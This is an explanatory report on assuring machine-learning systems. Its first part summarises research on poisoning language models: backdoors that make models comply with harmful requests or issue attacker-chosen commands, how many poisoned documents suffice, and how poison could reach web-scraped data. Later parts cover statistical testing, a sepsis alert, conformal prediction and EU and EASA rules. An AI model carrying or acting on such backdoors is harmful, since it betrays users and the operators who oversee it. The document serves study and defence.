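Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, and much of it comes from public websites that strangers can edit. Researchers have tested how much bad text it takes to corrupt a model, whether an attacker could get that much into a real training set, and how well developers can find the damage. Most of their experiments concern backdoors that a particular trigger sets off.

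### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach that share, so attacks on very large models seemed impractical. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

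Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and every combination was run three times. The documents were designed to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

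The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model trained on a standard amount of text, but only 0.00016% for the largest model. The largest model was just as vulnerable, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their backdoor made Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The formula they fitted to these runs implies that an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned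 examples to reach the same success rate, again almost regardless of the amount of clean data.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the backdoor faded slowly, and how slowly depended on the earlier mix of clean and poisoned text. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones removed the backdoor almost entirely.

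A small test of safety training also succeeded, but under favourable conditions. The backdoor made models answer in German, and the corrective examples taught them to answer even German questions in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose corrective examples so precisely.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model today. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could train a leading model to do something as complex as stealing data.

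### A harmful backdoor followed through all of training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text. They then followed the backdoor through the later stages of training, which used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

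Here 250 documents were not enough, and no agent issued the command in five runs covering all three model sizes. When a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with 2,500 documents was given 32 attempts at each prompt, it issued the command at least once on only 1.4% of prompts. These were single runs, and they do not show why the attack failed. The models may not have learned the behaviour from so few documents, or later training may have erased it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a pretrained model cannot yet act as an agent.

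The attack worked much better when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. The table shows the results for a trigger that can occur in an ordinary request.

| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
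| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so larger models were more vulnerable to the same share of poisoned data. A rarer trigger was much less effective and reached only 10.5% in the largest model. Results for the smaller models ranged widely, so a single run can establish little.

In the 4-billion-parameter models, the rate stayed between 91% and 93% after each of the three clean training stages. The first two stages included examples of safe responses, but unlike the corrective examples in the earlier study, none of this training targeted the backdoor. The backdoor also did not show up on general benchmarks, where the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and a clean model averaged 58.3%.

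There is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a simple backdoor, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, stays nearly constant as models grow. Creating a harmful action that survives the rest of training seems to require many more documents, and nobody yet knows whether that number also stays constant.

### When clean data help and when they don't

Some kinds of poisoning depend on the share of bad data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a general preference for a particular person, country or religion that appeared without a trigger. In their tests, poisoning 40% of the examples was as effective in a dataset of 5,000 as in one of 10,000.

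Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general quality also declines as the share of poisoned text grows. The decline was roughly proportional to a power of that share. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the power can be less than one. If the power were one half, removing 99% of the poison would still leave a tenth of the damage.

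A likely reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the model's response to that trigger. By contrast, clean examples directly contradict a general bias.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples, but it never showed the intended behaviour. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model showed the behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its answers to other prompts. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone had no such effect.

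They explain this with a linear model. Suppose that each poisoned example has two features, the task with size 3 and the trigger with size 1, and that an output of 1 means the attacker's behaviour. The weights must then satisfy

3 × w_task + 1 × w_trigger = 1.

Training that favours small weights gives w_task = 0.3 and w_trigger = 0.1. The task contributes 0.9 of the output and the trigger only 0.1, so the trigger has little effect in a different task. Adding clean examples, which have the same task but no trigger and a correct output of 0, pushes w_task to 0 and w_trigger to 1. The trigger then produces the full behaviour in any task.

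The effect isn't limited to language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 mislabelled images that contained a trigger. The trigger caused the intended error in 9.8% of test images of other digits. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the trigger to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. A customer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may therefore find nothing, and then create a working backdoor by combining it with good data.

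These results weaken assurances based on the share of clean data. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, a supplier could truthfully state that more than 99.999% of the text was clean. Random inspection would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the training set would contain about 260 million of them, and an inspector who read 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

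A limit on the number of bad records is more useful, and partition-and-vote certificates provide one. The median certificate in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment covered more bad fine-tuning examples than the 50 to 90 used in successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Covering 250 bad pretraining documents is much less practical, because it would require pretraining hundreds of models.

### Whether attackers can reach the training data

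In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued that outsiders could alter widely used datasets. Some datasets contain links instead of files, so an attacker who buys a linked web address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of altering about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the captioned-image dataset LAION-400M, at about $60. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that datasets take from Wikipedia.

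Publishers can counter the first attack by storing the files or publishing a hash of each one, as long as the files were genuine when collected. Wikipedia is also a small part of some newer datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies about 97%.

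Graf and colleagues therefore asked how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed all the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying these gives

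0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of attempts. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

The estimate may be too high, because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. Many sites require an account or have moderators who delete suspicious comments. Text in automatically placed advertisements, another possible route for an attacker, did not reach the training data because it does not appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

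The filters did little to distinguish pages with inserted comments from unaltered ones. They removed 94.5% of pages with inserted comments, but also 92.8% of pages with their original comments. The filters screen for low-quality text, and a fluent false statement can pass them as easily as a true one.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document experiments but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. A developer who rewrites all web text may therefore protect a model from the simplest backdoors but still train it on misinformation.

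Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the effect of such misinformation, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias that poisoned text had given it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The command backdoor showed the opposite trend, so neither experiment supports a general rule about model size.

### Filters that look for poison

Developers can also search their data for poison, and this works well when the poison is conspicuous. Draganov and colleagues tried two filters on a standard backdoor dataset, one based on unusual word frequencies and the other using a language model as a judge. Both found every poisoned example, although the judge also flagged 6% of the clean ones.

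Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences against their own attack, and none reliably stopped it, even when a filter was given a full description of the attack. A clean result from a filter is therefore evidence that a dataset contains no known, conspicuous attack, but it does not prove that the dataset is free of poison.

### Finding a backdoor after training

Anyone who receives a finished model has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Ordinary malware scanners can find malicious code in a model's files, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoor is part of the weights and needs no such code.

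The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started a programme on backdoors in machine-learning models in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detecting them. One is to look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. This is fast and works best on small models when inspectors have similar models for comparison, but it becomes much less effective on large ones. The other is to search for an input that triggers the backdoor. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computation.

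Methods that worked for images often failed for text. Models also learn accidental triggers from their data, such as a grassy background that makes a classifier report a cow, so a detector may find a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples. A scanner from Microsoft uses this to make the search for triggers easier. It extracts memorised text and looks for phrases that produce unusual patterns inside the model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, it reconstructed working triggers for most of the models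 with a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code.

The scanner performed well, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The method also focuses on fixed triggers, as AI News notes.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. In a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the model generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

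A detector's error rate can also depend on how a supplier trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still found every backdoored model in that test. The developers could correct the error because they knew which models were clean, but customers normally don't have that information.

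Customers who can only send prompts to a model have fewer ways to detect a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The method triggered a backdoor from 23 of 120 combinations of model and starting prompt, compared with one of 120 when the testers repeated the same prompt. All the models had a backdoor, but the method still failed to trigger one in about four out of five searches.

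Direct questions can reveal some general biases. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, an automated judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model with a planted political preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Finding a backdoor does not make the model safe to use. Reese and colleagues report that no method reliably removes a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. Current methods can weaken a backdoor, but an operator cannot be certain that it is gone and may have to replace the model.

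## Statistical testing and what it misses

A customer who can neither prove a property of a model nor inspect its training can still run the model many times and count the failures. This works for models of any size. How useful the count is depends on how rare failures have to be and how closely the test resembles the model's later use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, independently of all other trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can reject any p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest p that the tester cannot reject satisfies

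(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 100. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The remaining 5% also matters to buyers. If 100 suppliers each offer a model that fails slightly more often than 3/n, about five of those models will still complete n trials without a failure and pass.

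### Failures too rare to test for

Designers of aircraft systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If each hour counts as a trial, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing even one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once, and Butler and Finelli thought few projects could afford more than ten copies.

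They also asked whether repairs could shorten the process. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years, which matches the figure above only by coincidence.

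Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as a single program. Networks that learn from the same data are also likely to share errors.

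Testing is more practical for a system that runs rarely and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure at the same target. A bearing estimator might run about once a day. But that testing would take over 400 million different bearing histories with known failure times, and no airline has that many worn-out bearings.

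Driverless cars have a less demanding target because human drivers set the standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

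That figure assumes nobody dies during the test. A developer who wants to measure the death rate, rather than show that it is below a limit, has to wait for deaths to occur. The relative uncertainty of a count of x random events is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

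Events less serious than deaths are easier to measure. Police and other official records contain 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate. For deaths, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to judge safety accurately until many of the cars were on the roads. Robotaxi fleets now gather mileage on this scale, but with passengers aboard.

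### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes independent trials. If engineers take 100 readings from each of 30 bearings, they have 3,000 readings, but readings from the same bearing are so similar that the model will probably handle all of them correctly or none. The test may then be worth only about 30 trials, which is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10, but not below one in 1,000.

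The trials must also match the conditions of use. Suppose an estimator fails on one reading in 10,000 from temperate routes and one in 100 from desert routes, where heat changes the vibration. If 1% of the test readings come from desert routes, the overall failure rate is about one in 5,000. A test of 3,000 readings then has a 55% chance of showing no failures, which would let the supplier claim a rate below one in 1,000. An airline that flies half its routes over deserts will see a failure rate of about one in 200 with the same network.

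This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. The airline could correct the estimate if it knew the failure rate on each kind of route. It could not correct it if the test contained no desert readings, or if a new lubricant changed the relation between vibration and wear. More tests under the old conditions would make the supplier more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

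Finally, the model must stay the same. When programmers change one part of a conventional program, they can sometimes argue that earlier tests of the other parts still count. Retraining a network can change every weight, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero. If the fleet of 100 test cars received a retrained model every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. With no deaths, this would support only the claim that the death rate is below 167 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

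Developers usually have good reasons to expect an update to improve a model, and ignoring all earlier evidence would be wasteful. But using that evidence after an update requires an argument about how much the update could have changed the model, and the test results cannot provide one. Many failures also prompt updates. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the model and reruns the same test, a pass shows only that the model now passes a test it was trained to pass.

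### A sepsis alert in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in June 2021.

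Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

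The two sets of figures differed largely because Epic and the researchers counted different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. A model developed this way learns partly to predict what doctors have already noticed. The researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not meaningful to hospitals or patients.

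Hospitals also differ in their patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A trial at one hospital, however large, could not have shown this range.

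Epic released a new version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. The new model uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The table compares the sites at the score cutoff that identified 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

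| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside results agree with the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the developer, had reported. The new version also did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would miss many more patients.

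The last column concerns patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. If they are counted as missed cases, the alert at Michigan finds about 42% of all sepsis cases instead of 60%. A hospital that read only the AUC would not know about this limit of the operational design domain.

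Using an alert can also affect the data used to test it. Staff who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the study partly used those orders to classify patients as having sepsis. The model would then look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went live, which suggests the effect was small, but they could not rule it out.

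A second study from 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues), shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. The researchers ran the new version silently during 198,494 hospital visits, so that it could not influence anyone. They compared the same scores with three established definitions, which classified between 2,366 and 5,832 of the visits as sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Under the international definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors commonly request when they suspect sepsis.

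Good evidence about a model does not always reach the people who rely on it. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, three years after the new one came out.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can attach a margin of error to each of a model's answers instead of estimating how often the model is wrong. Conformal prediction chooses the margin so that it contains the truth with a stated probability. It treats the model as a black box and needs only calibration examples from outside the training set.

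Suppose an airline has 19 such bearings and knows how long each lasted. It runs the estimator on them and sorts the errors by size, ignoring their sign. The 18th smallest error is 120 hours. When the estimator predicts 900 hours for a new bearing, the airline therefore reports a range of 780 to 1,020 hours. A range built this way has at least a 90% chance of containing the true lifetime.

If the new bearing comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The probability that it takes one of the first 18 places, and is therefore no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, is 18/20, or 90%. This proof does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. In general, for n calibration examples and a permitted error rate of α, the margin is the calibration error in place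 (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Conformal prediction does not avoid the problem of rare failures. For an error rate of 1%, the formula requires the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which does not exist. The airline would need at least 99 bearings for that error rate, and almost a billion for an error rate of one in a billion.

The 90% is also an average over different sets of calibration bearings, and an airline has only one set. With 19 bearings, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage of the resulting ranges is below 80%. With 999 bearings, the coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

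The 90% coverage rate is also an average over different kinds of bearing. If 90% of the fleet's bearings are of a common type and 10% of a rare one, the ranges could contain the true value for 95% of the common bearings and only 45% of the rare ones, and the average would still be 90%. The airline can calibrate each type separately if it has enough examples of both. But no method of this kind can guarantee useful ranges with 90% coverage for every individual bearing without further assumptions, because nobody can check a rate for a bearing that occurs only once.

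The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Suppose the tenth smallest calibration error was 60 hours, and that hotter routes double every error. A range of 120 hours either way now contains the true value only if the error would have been at most 60 hours on the old routes. By the same ranking argument, this has probability 10/20, so coverage falls from 90% to 50%. The airline would see the same ranges as before and would learn of the change only when bearings failed earlier or later than the ranges predicted.

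If the mixture of inputs has changed in a known way, engineers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. They can also recalibrate as new results arrive, but for bearings those results may come only after hundreds of hours of flight.

### Why passing known attacks is weak evidence

The rule of three does not apply to attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. A model might fail only when each of 20 readings lies in the worst tenth of its range. A random input in the perturbation set has a 10^−20 chance of meeting this condition, so no practical amount of random testing would be likely to find the failure. An attacker who knows which direction is harmful for each reading can set all 20 in one attempt.

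Researchers test models with programs that search for harmful inputs, but a search may find nothing because it was too weak. A defence can also make a particular search fail without removing the harmful inputs, and a developer who tests only with known attacks will not notice that those inputs remain.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year, leaving out two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine shared a flaw that made the usual attacks unreliable. The researchers designed new attacks for each of the seven and, within the limits its developers had set for attackers, defeated six completely and one partly. They also point out that a defence fails if even one attack works, so a defender has to show that none does.

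The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

One of the two image defences without the flaw trained the network on attacked images. It classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by about eight of the 255 brightness steps. Later networks trained in broadly the same way have done better. The highest score for changes of this size is 71.07% in CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a listing from April 2026. It has only three entries, the newest from 2023, so the current record may be higher.

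The 71% score is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because the test uses a standard collection of attacks and a better attack could only lower the score. Certified accuracy, which was about 35% for changes of this size in the 2026 verification competition, is a lower limit that no future attack can reduce. The two figures come from different networks, so they do not give a range for the robustness of either one. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in the 71% is less than one percentage point, but nobody can put a similar margin on the effect of attacks not yet invented.

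## What laws and standards require and what can be checked

Whether a company may sell an image classifier depends on laws, technical standards and regulators, not on a certified accuracy of 35% or a tested accuracy of 71% alone. These rules mostly describe robustness and data quality in words. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and safety components in products such as lifts.

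### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, keep track of where it came from, and look for gaps and biases. The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.

Engineers can measure some of this. For example, two people can independently label the same 1,000 records to look for labelling errors. If they disagree on 20 records, at least 20 of their 2,000 labels are wrong. The true number may be higher, because both people may make the same mistake, especially if they rely on the same faulty sensor. Engineers can also compare a dataset with the conditions of use, and might find too few readings from desert routes.

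But they have to decide which conditions to compare, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for a "sufficiently" representative dataset. "Best extent possible" also depends on cost and effort. A 1% error rate might be acceptable where experts disagree about the right label, but not where rechecking the maintenance log would have corrected the errors.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a system to maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the levels that the developer tested, so a buyer should see some evidence. However, the developer chooses what to measure. One supplier could report that its bearing monitor is locally robust at 90% of test readings with ε = 0.2, and another could report 99% with ε = 0.05. A verifier can check both claims, but the Act does not set out how to decide which monitor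 is better or whether either level is appropriate.

The Act also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to do this. Against attackers, developers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A developer can show that it filtered its data and kept signed copies, but it normally can't show that no poison remains. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. An inspector can therefore check whether the developer took the measures, but not whether they worked against an unknown attack.

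The vague wording is reasonable because the same two articles cover software that ranks job applicants and software that stops a lift, and no single value of ε makes sense for both. The EU leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows such a standard, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. If developers ever get numerical thresholds, they will most likely come from these standards.

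### When the requirements apply

As of December 2026, Articles 10 and 15 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems in regulated products a year later. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Some other rules started to apply on 2 December 2026, but THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) shows that they concern sexual imagery and the marking of AI-generated content.

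Late standards were one reason for the delay. The recitals of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite the "delayed preparation of standards" as one cause of a heavier burden than expected. Without a harmonised standard, each developer has to choose and defend its own interpretation of "appropriate". A finished standard may not remove that task, because it could describe how to choose a threshold without setting one.

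The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. A system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only to improve performance or efficiency. For example, a system that estimates bearing life in lifts would not fulfil a safety function if its provider offered it solely to save on spare parts, even though a wrong estimate could leave a worn bearing in the lift.

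Separate rules apply to some products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a "sectoral approach", in which machinery law takes the leading role. Aviation already had a similar arrangement, so EASA has to turn the AI Act's requirements into rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other parts of the industry.

### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

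Until then, developers rely mainly on the guidance in EASA's concept papers. EASA based the rulemaking on the current one, Issue 2, published in March 2024. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no human present.

The central idea in these documents is learning assurance, which *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes as extending conventional assurance to training data and model performance. The developer must show with adequate confidence that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model is robust and works on new data.

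EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the NPA would require developers to define each system's operational domain and show that their training, validation and test data represent it. The datasets would also have to be traceable and independent of each other. For the bearing estimator, independence would rule out training on one half of a bearing's recordings and testing on the other half, a split that would make the estimator look better than it is.

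According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's guidance on robustness calls for evidence that the model's behaviour is stable across the whole operational design domain, including unusual combinations of conditions. This is a much broader requirement than stability near test points. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that developers must show the domain contains no safety gaps. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small cells and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

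Dividing just ten conditions, such as load, temperature and age, into ten intervals each gives 10 billion cells, most of which would contain no data. A verifier can sometimes cover a whole cell without data from every point in it. But the bearing estimator receives hundreds of sensor readings, and no simple formula turns "a five-year-old bearing at 40 degrees" into a range for each reading.

The boundary of the domain is also hard to find. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested a method that learns the boundary from 1,000 example points. The method wrongly accepted 1.6% of points outside a ring-shaped domain in one test with two conditions, and 86.4% of outside points in a test with five conditions at the same threshold. A stricter threshold would have worked better, but engineers on a real project usually don't know the true boundary,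 so they can't tune the threshold against it.

EASA also wants developers to give quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than it did in development. The simplest kind uses an independent test set. If a model makes errors on a measured share of n test inputs, then with probability 1 − δ its true error rate satisfies

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

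With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the added margin is √(3.0/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. A measured error of 2% therefore supports a claim that the true rate is at most 3.2%. A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.5 million inputs. The formula holds for any model, however large, but it requires the same assumptions about the test inputs as the rule of three, and it bounds only the average error.

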